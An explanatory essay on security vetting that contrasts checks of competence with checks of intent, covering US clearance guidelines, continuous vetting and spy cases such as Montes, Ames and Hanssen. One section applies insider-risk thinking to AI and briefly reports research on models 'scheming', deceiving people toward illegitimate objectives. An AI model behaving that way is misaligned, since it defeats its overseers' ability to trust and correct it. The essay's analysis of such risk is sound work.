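# Vetting hidden loyalty and intent in people, and what it offers for judging AI goals

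## What is the difference between checking competence and checking intent?

Personnel vetting checks whether an organisation should trust someone with access to things it values, such as secrets, money or a passenger aircraft. Governments vet people before granting them a security clearance to handle classified information, and some agencies also give them a polygraph (lie detector) test. Many employers run insider-threat programs to monitor staff for warning signs after they start work. Doctors periodically certify that pilots are medically fit to fly. A competence check, which is more familiar, instead tests whether a person can do a task, for instance through a written exam or an hour in a flight simulator.

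Instructors and examiners rated the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 above standard in his training and recurrent checks, according to French accident investigators' findings reported in Aerossurance's *Germanwings*. On 24 March 2015 he deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Supervisors at the US Defense Intelligence Agency considered analyst Ana Montes a stellar employee and gave her the highest marks in successive annual appraisals, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). She was also spying for Cuba, whose intelligence service had recruited her in 1984, the year before she joined the agency.

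Both verdicts were correct about competence. The co-pilot could fly, and Montes was a good analyst whose reputation got her the access that made her useful to Havana. Competence and intent are separate properties, and a high score on one is very little evidence about the other.

### What makes someone trustworthy

Security specialists call people with this sort of access insiders, though they disagree about how widely to use the word. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, use it narrowly, for a person "who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Martin used to head the British government centre that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. The British authority on personnel security used a similar definition for years but changed it in 2023 (Martin and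 Mercer, 2025, *I'm Sorry Dave*, a preprint of the same work). The new definition covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, which makes every employee an insider.

The wider sense suits vetting better because vetters must work before anyone knows who will betray what. In this sense, an insider is a person or system that an organisation trusts with access to things it values, and that could use this access to cause harm. Even an honest payroll clerk is an insider if they can see every colleague's bank details.

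Martin and Mercer use an established model with four dimensions to judge whether an insider deserves trust. Someone with benign intentions means well towards you or your organisation and intends to act in its interests. Someone with integrity generally treats other people by acceptable ethical standards. Someone competent is able to do what you expect of them, and someone consistent reliably does what they say they will do.

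A set task can fully test competence, but not intent. An examiner who wants to know whether a pilot can land in a crosswind can simulate one and watch. A good landing is convincing evidence because, luck aside, a pilot without the skill couldn't do it. A skilled pilot can still fail on purpose, so a pass is stronger evidence than a fail.

Tests can partly measure consistency. Airlines repeat their flying checks for this reason, but an employer mostly learns whether someone keeps their word over ten years by employing them. Integrity is harder to test. A manager can leave cash in an open drawer, but a candidate who suspects a test will leave the cash alone, which shows only that the candidate knows what honesty looks like. No task can test for benign intentions, because a hostile person with enough skill can do whatever a friendly one can. Montes wrote papers on El Salvador and Guatemala that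 policymakers praised for their clarity, and a loyal analyst of equal talent would have written much the same papers.

In the preprint, Martin and Mercer list competence a second time, among the characteristics that distinguish one harmful insider from another, because an insider's skills limit the damage they can do. An employer who selects strongly for ability but weakly for intent therefore increases the damage that a mistake about intent could cause.

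### Why intent is harder to check

Vetters have to infer intent from indirect signs. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which US agencies follow when granting clearances, state that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." These indicators include support for acts against the United States and a habit of putting another country's interests first. Their absence is only weak evidence of loyalty, because a loyal employee and a careful spy both leave a clean file.

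Much of the remaining evidence about intent comes from the person under scrutiny. A flying examiner does not need the candidate to be honest, but the US vetting process relies on applicants to supply the relevant facts about their background and character, and it treats deliberate falsification as a serious matter in itself. Martin and Mercer note that even when people believe their explanations of why they acted, those explanations may not match the psychological processes behind the act.

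Intent can also change after the check. Flying skill tends to fade gradually, and the next simulator session shows the decline, but loyalty can change in an evening. When the FBI investigated Montes in 1980 for a job at the Department of Justice, its sources described her as loyal and very moral, which may well have been true then. Four years later she met a Cuban official over dinner in New York and agreed to help. When the Defense Intelligence Agency considered her application in 1985, its security staff included the 1980 investigation in their review, although she had been recruited since then.

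According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders who cause harm become active only after joining, and fewer arrive with hostile plans. Security specialists therefore divide protective measures by timing. Pre-trust measures are the steps an organisation takes before it grants access, such as a criminal records search. In-trust measures are those it takes while the access lasts, such as software that alerts security staff when an employee starts copying unusual numbers of files. The British Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) acknowledges that the checks behind a clearance offer only a "snapshot" and calls for active management afterwards. Even so, formal reviews of Developed Vetting, the highest British clearance, may be up to seven years apart.

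Finally, the person may want to hide the answer. This is the biggest difference from a competence check, because the person is then working against the tester. In June 1986 a government investigator asked Montes about her loyalty, and she replied that the Constitution gave her the right to criticise US policy. After her arrest she told debriefers that she had realised, particularly since that interview, that she must be much more careful about voicing her opinions. So the check had changed the evidence that later checks would find. She also took care never to carry classified documents out of the building, and instead memorised what she wanted to pass on.

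Concealment also distorts what we can learn from past cases. Organisations that find no hostile insiders tend to conclude that they have none, and Martin and Mercer argue that the problem is therefore larger than it looks. One counterintelligence official, reflecting on the Montes case, told the Department of Defense Inspector General, "We only really catch the dumb spies". If that is even partly right, profiles of known spies describe the ones who made mistakes, and vetters who rely on those profiles will look for the wrong people.

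### Disloyal, vulnerable, unreliable or ill

A vetting officer's doubts about an applicant may concern any of four different problems, which vetting tends to treat as one. The applicant may already be disloyal and serving another country or cause. They may be loyal but vulnerable to being bribed, blackmailed or frightened into betrayal. They may be unreliable, losing documents, ignoring rules or talking too much with no hostile aim. Or they may have an illness that impairs their judgement.

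In 1957 the US Commission on Government Security proposed separating loyalty cases from other security cases. According to a press account, *Security Report Urges Revamping of U.S. Program*, the commission reasoned that a man who talks too freely when drunk or is open to blackmail is a security risk but may still be a loyal American.

Current rules list the four problems separately but combine them in the decision. The US guidelines have thirteen headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, personal conduct, finances and psychological conditions, but the official applying them must make one overall judgement of risk. In Britain, the Cabinet Office has a single list of things a vetter may consider, which includes extreme beliefs, vulnerability to pressure, poor judgement and serious physical or psychological disorders.

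Evidence about a person's money can point to all four. Under the US guidelines, heavy debt raises the risk that someone will turn to illegal acts for funds, which is a vulnerability. Debt may also reveal poor self-control or an unwillingness to follow rules, which is unreliability, or it may result from compulsive gambling or another mental health condition. Unexplained wealth is suspicious because it may be payment for espionage already under way. An official cannot learn from a credit report which of these explanations is true, and some spies leave no money trail. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who reportedly took up to $2.5 million from Moscow, left one, but Montes lived frugally in a modest flat and maintained that she would have refused any payment.

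It is still reasonable to merge the four, because a leak does the same damage whether it results from malice, blackmail or drink, and the official has only one decision to make. US rules require officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they can refuse an applicant without establishing which problem the applicant has.

The argument is weaker when an employer must decide what to do about someone already in post, because the remedies differ so much. The employer must remove a disloyal insider's access, but a vulnerable insider may need only help with a debt, or a chance to tell the employer a secret that a blackmailer could use. Accordingly, under Security Executive Agent guidelines, steps to reduce vulnerability count in a person's favour, as does keeping to treatment for a psychological condition that responds readily to it. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*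 tells applicants that the agency asks about their private lives only to learn whether somebody could use those details maliciously.

An institution that treats competence and intent as a single quality called trustworthiness can also look for the wrong evidence. Asking about foreign contacts will not reveal that a pilot is depressed, and a medical exam will not reveal that a healthy person is an ideologue. The institution can pass someone on the wrong test and believe it has vetted them properly.

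### Two kinds of mistake

A false positive is an innocent person whom a check flags, such as a loyal engineer who loses a clearance over a brother abroad. A false negative is a guilty person whom a check clears, as the 1991 reinvestigation cleared Montes. The share of flags that are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people examined who have the trait the check looks for. If 5 of a ministry's 50,000 staff are spies, the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

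When spies are rare, even a very good test will flag mostly loyal employees. A test that catches all 5 spies in a workforce of about 50,000, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else, will flag about 500 loyal employees, so 99 of every 100 people under suspicion will be innocent. Flying examiners rarely face this problem, because plenty of learners cannot fly yet and most of those who fail deserve to.

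Mistakes about competence are also easier to discover than mistakes about intent. A pilot who passed by luck will soon make bad landings in front of colleagues, but Montes spied for sixteen years after her first clearance at the agency, and an engineer who loses a clearance never gets the chance to prove the decision wrong. Vetters therefore get little feedback on which of their methods work. Martin and Mercer, who are sympathetic to the profession, describe personnel security as an immature discipline whose customs rest on limited evidence of effectiveness.

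### Why people now ask the question about AI

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from large quantities of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Alignment is how closely an AI system's goals match those its developers and users intend. Developers can test a model's competence much as an instructor tests a pilot's, but the score does not reveal the model's goals. Organisations are giving models access to data and systems that were once open only to staff. In January 2025, Martin and Mercer argued in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that replacing "person" with "entity" is enough to make the definition of an insider cover AI.

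How much of human vetting carries over to AI is contested. Martin and Mercer think that three of the four dimensions, integrity, competence and consistency, translate reasonably well, but that benign intentions apply less clearly. In their preprint, they explain that a model's training data and instructions shape its outputs. They have also changed how they describe the danger. In their January commentary, they cited research in which models were already capable of "scheming", or deceiving people in pursuit of illegitimate objectives. By October they were arguing that misleading behaviour in language models is not a sign of deceitful intent, because the models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. For security purposes, they settle on a narrower notion of intent, which can be found in a model's design, in its instructions, or in behaviour that emerges without anyone having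 planned it.

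## How does a security clearance decision judge loyalty?

Most US security clearances are either Secret or Top Secret. For both, investigators collect evidence about the applicant, and an official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw the clearance. The Security Executive Agent's 2017 guidelines require clearance holders to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". No test can confirm loyalty, so adjudicators mostly judge whether someone is honest, careful and hard to pressure, and treat those who pass as loyal unless something in the file suggests otherwise.

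### The questionnaire and the investigation

A government agency or contractor has to sponsor each application for a security clearance. At the intelligence agencies, recruits start the process only after a conditional job offer, and it takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's applicant guide, *Security Clearance Process*.

The applicant first completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. In the form's instructions, OPM, the federal personnel office, says officials weigh each answer by how recent, serious and relevant it is and whether it fits everything else they know. They may also compare it with the person's answers on earlier forms. Applicants who lie can lose their jobs or be prosecuted. To encourage honesty, the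 government promises not to use truthful answers about drugs, computer misuse or links to violent groups as evidence in a later criminal case.

Only a few questions on the form are about loyalty. Applicants must state whether they have ever belonged to a terrorist organisation or to a group that aims to overthrow the government by force, but a spy can answer no. The form is more useful as a long set of claims that investigators can check.

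Most of those investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It conducts around two million background investigations a year, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Many of these are for government jobs that need no clearance. Investigators search police, court, credit and employment records and interview the applicant. For Top Secret cases they also interview neighbours, colleagues and others who know the applicant. Some agencies add a polygraph or a psychological evaluation.

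In early 2026, the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret ones, took an average of 148 days from start to finish, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. Most new staff do not wait that long. About 80 per cent could start work after a preliminary decision based on quick checks such as fingerprints, according to incomplete agency data in the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

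### Thirteen guidelines, one of them about allegiance

Adjudicators compare the completed file with the thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which applies across the executive branch. Each guideline briefly explains a concern, then lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could mitigate the concern.

The table sorts the guidelines by the problem each one mainly detects. The sorting is approximate, since several headings cover more than one problem.

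| Guideline | Typical disqualifying facts | Mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, terrorism or sedition | Disloyalty |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives or property abroad that create leverage | Vulnerability |
| C. Foreign preference | Concealing a foreign passport, taking a foreign government post | Divided loyalty, judged by conduct |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal or compulsive conduct, or conduct open to blackmail | Vulnerability |
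| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the form, a pattern of breaking rules | Unreliability |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | Unreliability |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunkenness at work, ignoring treatment advice | Unreliability |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal use, failed drug tests | Unreliability |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that may impair judgement, refusal of treatment | Illness |
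| J. Criminal conduct | Convictions, or credible evidence of crime without one | Unreliability |
| K. Handling protected information | Taking secrets home, looking at files without need | Unreliability |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign government or organisation | Vulnerability |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access to computer systems | Unreliability |

Seven of the thirteen guidelines mainly concern reliability and three concern vulnerability. Only Guideline A is about allegiance itself, and everything it lists is something an outsider could observe, such as taking part in sabotage or associating with people who plan it.

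Guideline C is the closest to Guideline A, but adjudicators apply it to conduct as well. A second citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone, though hiding the second passport can.

The emphasis on reliability rests on the assumption that someone who ignores ordinary rules is more likely to ignore the rules on secrets. That is plausible for careless people, and perhaps for impulsive ones, but much less so for a disciplined spy such as Montes, who had good reason to follow the ordinary rules.

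### How adjudicators weigh the evidence

Adjudicators do not add up points. Under the whole-person concept, they consider all the reliable information they have about someone, good and bad, and reach what the guidelines describe as "an overall common sense judgment". Nine factors guide them, which DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* sets out on a single page. Three describe the conduct:

- its nature, extent and seriousness
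- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
- how often it happened and how recently

Three concern the person at the time:

- age and maturity
- how far they acted voluntarily
- their motive

The remaining three are about the future:

- rehabilitation or other lasting changes in behaviour
- the potential for pressure, coercion or exploitation
- the likelihood that the conduct will continue or recur

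The guidelines contain no figure for how much debt is too much, how many foreign relatives are too many, or how many years must pass before an old offence stops counting. A few rules are fixed, though. Since 2008, a law called the Bond Amendment has forbidden agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and they cannot waive this ban. For the most sensitive programmes, agencies also need a special waiver to clear someone who has served a year or more in prison.

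Adjudicators may not refuse someone a clearance only because they have sought counselling, or act only on the technical reading of a polygraph. In practice, few troops lose their clearances because of mental health problems, Winkie (2023) reported in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*.

Because there are no fixed thresholds, adjudicators can treat someone bankrupted by gambling differently from someone bankrupted by a hospital bill. But two competent adjudicators can also disagree about the same file, and neither can prove the other wrong. Any doubt must be resolved in favour of national security, so many of these cases go against the applicant. An adjudicator with some doubt can sometimes still grant the clearance with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

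### A worked example

Linh Tran, an invented example, is a 38-year-old software engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance for her job. She moved to the United States from Vietnam at 12 and became a citizen at 19. Her mother, a retired teacher, and her brother, who repairs motorcycles, live in Da Nang, and she phones her mother every week. Six years ago she lost her job and fell behind on $31,000 of credit card debt. Two years later she agreed to a repayment plan, and she now owes $8,000. She lists all of this on her SF-86 but leaves out a $2,400 medical bill that has gone to a collection agency.

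Her family raises a concern under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, if Vietnamese officials could plausibly use them to put pressure on her. She cannot argue that the contact is casual, because she calls every week. In her favour, neither relative works for the government, and she has a husband, children and a 26-year history in the United States. An adjudicator may conclude that her ties to the United States are so deep that she would put American interests first in any conflict. That is a judgement about loyalty, but oddly, positive evidence of loyalty fits most clearly under this mitigating condition in Guideline B rather than under the allegiance guideline.

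The debts count against her under Guideline F as a history of not meeting financial obligations. Two mitigating conditions fit her well, because she lost her job for reasons beyond her control and then acted responsibly, and because she is keeping to a repayment plan she started herself.

Linh also left a bill off her form. Omitting a relevant fact is disqualifying under Guideline E if the omission was deliberate. Suppose that Linh raises the bill at the start of her interview and explains that she found the letter after submitting the form. Under the guidelines, a prompt correction counts in the applicant's favor if she makes it before anyone confronts her. Under the nine factors, the lapse is small, it happened once, and it is unlikely to recur. Nobody can blackmail her over the debt now that the government knows about it. An adjudicator would probably grant the clearance, perhaps with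 a warning about her finances, though a stricter one could refuse.

Now suppose she says nothing until the investigator shows her the credit report, then admits she left the bill out from embarrassment. Her debts, family and loyalty are the same, but she has deliberately concealed something and failed to correct it in time. She could lose the clearance over a $2,400 bill that would have caused little trouble if she had listed it.

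This is harsh but makes some sense, because investigators can catch a false answer. However, a competent spy will also list the medical bill truthfully.

Guideline B can be even harsher. If Linh's brother worked for Vietnam's security police, she might well be refused a clearance even if she had done nothing wrong.

### Refusals and appeals

An adjudicator who intends to refuse a clearance to a contractor such as Linh starts a formal process with a written Statement of Reasons, which lists the relevant guidelines and the alleged facts. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which the department has since reissued with the current guidelines. The applicant can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the losing side can go to an appeal board. The government must prove any facts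 that the applicant disputes. The applicant must then persuade the judge that the clearance is justified, which reverses the usual position of someone accused of wrongdoing.

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which runs these hearings, also checks the statements. Its director, Perry Russell-Hunter, told an advisory committee in March 2026 that the office had reviewed 1,024 statements over the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). An error rate of almost 9 per cent is a good argument for the review, since a statement could end a career. Contractors have had these protections for 65 years, and the department is still working to extend them to service members and its own civilian staff.

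Russell-Hunter told the same meeting that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. People with serious problems may never apply, employers are unlikely to sponsor candidates they expect to fail, and some applicants withdraw, so the high rate does not mean that adjudicators are lenient or that nearly all applicants are trustworthy. It also does not measure how many of the 98 per cent deserved to pass.

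Public statistics on clearances are poor. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) appears to contain the last detailed government-wide count made public. It reports that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, and the rest could receive it if their work required it. The intelligence agencies' refusal and revocation rates are blacked out in the released copy. GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 42 per cent of the adjudication data inaccurate or incomplete.

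### What happens after approval

For decades, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every several years. An employee could go bankrupt a month after one review and not have to explain it until the next, unless they or a colleague reported it. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, continuous vetting has replaced these reviews. Automated checks search criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's service, and security staff look into any alerts. One component, the FBI's Rap Back service, notifies the government when police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file. DCSA is enrolling contractors in it in stages.

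DCSA had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting by December 2024, its then director, David Cattler, told reporters (Defense One, 2025). The agency retired its old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then, continuous vetting covered 78 per cent of the vetted workforce, including people in jobs without clearances, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Contractors' national security staff will also complete a new questionnaire every five years.

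Continuous vetting finds things that nobody has reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an analysis on a jobs site for cleared workers, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled in late 2025. People then have to resolve these alerts, and they are struggling to keep up. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the number of alert cases awaiting further investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", largely because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

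The main gain from continuous vetting is speed, since a security officer can now learn of an arrest in time to act on it. But the evidence is the same kind as before. Court records and credit reports can reveal a crime or a debt, but a change of allegiance usually appears in neither, so continuous vetting strengthens the checks on reliability much more than the check on loyalty. Programs that monitor behaviour at work are meant to fill some of that gap.

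### From loyalty boards to predictions of risk

The government once tried to judge loyalty much more directly. In March 1947, President Truman's Executive Order 9835 created a loyalty programme for federal civilian employees. Boards inside each agency could dismiss someone if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal to the government. Evidence of disloyalty included membership of, or even "sympathetic association" with, an organisation on the Attorney General's list of subversive groups. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to a reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty.

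Like today's adjudicators, the boards could not observe disloyalty directly, so they relied on memberships, friendships and reading habits, and often on informants whom the accused could not question. These methods produced a file on someone who had joined a left-wing group in the 1930s but not on a Soviet agent who had avoided such groups.

President Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. Officials now asked whether employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and no longer had to find the person disloyal. They could also consider drinking, dishonesty, illness and vulnerability to pressure. The 1957 commission wanted to undo this merger of loyalty with other risks. The order also listed "sexual perversion" as a concern, which agencies used to dismiss gay and lesbian staff in large numbers. Current rules forbid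 discrimination on the basis of sexual orientation.

Tully Legal's *The Origins of SEAD 4* traces the uniform guidelines for the whole executive branch to a 1995 executive order. The government issued the guidelines in 1997, and the 2017 version changed little of substance. Officials quoted in the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) expected the old and new texts to produce the same decisions when they adopted the new version. President Obama revoked Eisenhower's order in January 2017, but the phrase "clearly consistent" remains in the guidelines.

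The Supreme Court gave this approach its legal basis in Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had criminal convictions, had failed to disclose two earlier ones, and had a past drinking problem. He then lost his job and argued that the board that hears federal employees' appeals should be able to review the reasons for the denial.

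The court ruled against him by five votes to three. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that denying a clearance is a prediction that the person might compromise secrets, under pressure or for any other reason, and not a judgement of their character. Officials can base that prediction on things that are nobody's fault, such as close relatives in a hostile country. The majority concluded that an outside board without security expertise could not sensibly second-guess the prediction, and that nobody has a right to a clearance.

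Treating the decision as a prediction is more honest than the 1947 approach because the adjudicator does not have to claim to know a person's true loyalties. A refusal also does not label the person a traitor. But vetters get little feedback on their predictions, and the Egan ruling largely shields their reasoning from outside scrutiny that might have exposed bad habits.

### Loyal to whom?

Truman's boards looked for disloyalty to the government, the current guideline is about allegiance to the United States, and federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution. In an ordinary case these loyalties coincide, so an adjudicator never has to choose between them. President Trump's clearance revocations in 2025 made the difference matter in practice.

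On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14152, ordering officials to revoke the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter in October 2020. They had written that the release of emails said to come from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian information operation. The order also covered John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser. In March, Trump withdrew access from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced the revocation of 37 more clearances.

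In the January order, Trump accused the letter's signers of exploiting the prestige of the intelligence agencies to influence an election, and accused Bolton of putting sensitive information in a memoir for money. He said only that the March group's access was no longer in the national interest. Gabbard accused the people on her list of politicising or leaking intelligence. The government made a broader legal argument that authority over classified information belongs to the president and that, under Egan, the courts should not second-guess decisions about who may see it. Defenders add that former officials keep clearances mainly so that the government can consult them, so there is little reason to leave access with people a president will never consult.

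Critics, including several of the people affected, replied that Trump was punishing speech and legal work that the First Amendment protects. The letter's signers had stated openly that they had no evidence of Russian involvement, and they had submitted the text to the CIA before publishing it. The people who lost access did not get the usual individual review with a chance to respond. Critics also feared that serving officers might soften unwelcome conclusions if an angry president could end their careers. In December 2025, a federal judge, Amir Ali, temporarily blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance. Four other judges had already struck down orders against law firms that, among other measures, suspended their lawyers' clearances.

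The government has a strong claim to wide discretion, but a weaker case that all of these decisions were judgements about security. If a clearance decision predicts whether someone will betray secrets, signing a letter that the CIA has reviewed is weak evidence, and representing a whistleblower is even weaker. These acts are relevant only if the decision measures loyalty to the president, which none of the thirteen guidelines mentions. Bolton's case is harder, because Guideline K directly covers disclosing protected information.

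Trump did not need to change the guidelines to do any of this, and they appear not to have changed since. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the representative of the Director of National Intelligence described two personnel policies awaiting signature at the March 2026 committee meeting, and neither was a revision of SEAD 4. The vetting reforms of mid-2026 brought a new questionnaire and new investigative standards, but adjudicators were still applying the 2017 text. Contractors at the March meeting complained that, fourteen months after the first order, the government had still not issued formal guidance on what companies should do about board members who were former officials and had lost their clearances.

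## Have clearance checks caught people who became spies?

Clearance checks have seldom caught a spy. Most Americans known to have spied held a clearance when they started, and investigators usually found them later through surveillance, a tip or an informer in the foreign intelligence service they spied for. The checks may have kept out other people who would have spied, but nobody can count them.

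### The 209 known cases

The main evidence comes from PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986, a year after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who sold codes to Moscow for 17 years. PERSEREC's researchers keep a database of Americans involved in espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the fourth study based on it, covers 209 people who began spying, or trying to spy, in those years.

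The researchers found their cases in newspapers, biographies, court papers and other public sources. They included people convicted in court. They also included defectors, suicides and people who bargained for lesser charges, if the evidence of espionage was clear. Since 2008 they have also counted more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws, so the 209 people include a Tennessee professor who let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on Air Force drone research.

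Several coders reviewed each person's file using a shared codebook and chose a strongest motive for everyone. Herbig concedes that this choice was subjective, because the coders relied on written accounts and did not interview the spies. The table gives her counts, grouped by when each person began spying.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
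| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 (66%) |
| Volunteered to spy | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 (58%) |
| Strongest motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Strongest motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Strongest motive: grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Strongest motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |

Another 62 people held no clearance when they began spying, and the status of nine is unknown. Of the 62, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and 12 sold secrets they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. Vetters had approved about 150 of the 209 at some point, including those 12.

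More spies volunteer than are recruited, so a vetter who looks only for contact with foreign intelligence officers will miss many future spies because they have not yet made contact. Since 1990, divided loyalties (commitment to another country or cause ahead of the United States) have become almost as common a motive as money, partly because the definition of espionage has widened.

The figure for coercion is the most awkward for the clearance system. Adjudicators give a lot of attention to relatives abroad and to secrets that a blackmailer could exploit, yet coercion was the strongest motive for only five people, none of whom began spying after 1979. Herbig's data fit two possible explanations. Foreign services may rarely use blackmail because willing sellers are easier to manage, or the checks may have been good at excluding people who could be blackmailed.

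### When people turn

A check at entry can only catch someone who already means harm. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 American spies and concluded that very few people apply for access intending to spy. They allow for "a few exceptions" but do not say how many.

Other findings in the database support this. Half of those who began spying after 1990 were at least 40 years old. About a quarter of the 150 people had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they first tried to spy. The figure for crises is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Herbig and Wiskoff accept that most people have some sort of upset in any eight-month period.

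The exceptions could be very damaging. Larry Wu-tai Chin appears to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as a student in the 1940s. He joined the CIA in 1952 and spied until his arrest in 1985. A Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers, a Washington academic, and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. The State Department hired Myers and eventually gave him a Top Secret clearance. He and his wife worked for Cuba for thirty years.

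At least one would-be spy, Glenn Shriver, was never hired. He had taken about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers when he applied to the CIA in 2007, and he lied during the screening. He went to prison for four years. Public accounts do not make clear whether the screening exposed him or the FBI already knew about him.

Repeat checks are supposed to catch people who turn after they are hired. Herbig and Wiskoff list at least six people who went through vetting while they were spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviets and East Germans, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. James Clark had been part of a spy ring for ten years when he received a Secret clearance in 1986, after lying about his long involvement with Communist groups.

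The case of David Boone, an Army codebreaker on the same list, is more encouraging. He volunteered to spy for the Soviets in 1988, and two years later a reinvestigation found that he was in debt. The Army withdrew his access and he resigned. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998, when the FBI caught him in a sting. The reinvestigation had still cut off a spy's access because of his debts, which is roughly what the financial guideline is for.

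The prospect of reinvestigation can also push someone toward spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was deep in debt in 1984 with a review approaching. He feared that investigators would find the debts and end his career, so he tried to sell secrets about stealth aircraft to the Soviets, but the FBI intercepted him.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than twenty years when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and offered secrets for $50,000. He was short of money after a divorce. Within two months he had betrayed almost every important Soviet source he knew of, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them.

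No entry check could have predicted that Ames would become a spy, but there were plenty of warning signs by the time of later checks. Colleagues knew that he drank heavily, and he had once left a briefcase of classified papers on the New York subway. After 1985 he also paid cash for a $540,000 house and drove a Jaguar, on a salary of less than $70,000. He said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. A colleague reported the spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to check this explanation.

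The CIA polygraphed Aldrich Ames in 1986 and 1991, and he passed both times. During the second test he had trouble with questions about his finances, but the examiners cleared him after a further session.

The deaths of the CIA's Soviet sources eventually exposed Ames. A small CIA team set out to learn who had betrayed them, and in 1992 it matched large deposits in his bank account to dates on which he had met a Soviet diplomat. The FBI took over in 1993, searched his rubbish and arrested him in February 1994.

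Adjudicators are supposed to look for unexplained wealth, so the rules were adequate here, but for years nobody properly checked his story.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. The Department of Defense Inspector General records that he sold secrets to Moscow from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001, for more than $600,000. He worked in counterintelligence, so he knew how the FBI looked for spies.

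The FBI did not routinely polygraph serving agents, and in 25 years it never tested Hanssen. He spent his money less obviously than Ames did. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, but the FBI did not follow it up.

By the late 1990s the FBI knew that the Russians had another well-placed source, but it thought the spy was at the CIA. Investigators concentrated on Brian Kelley, a loyal CIA officer, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found that they "lost a measure of objectivity" as they did so. Kelley passed a polygraph but still spent well over a year on forced leave.

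The FBI discovered its mistake in 2000, when it bought a file on the unknown spy from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. Agents arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, responded with 21 recommendations, several about internal security and detecting spies inside the FBI.

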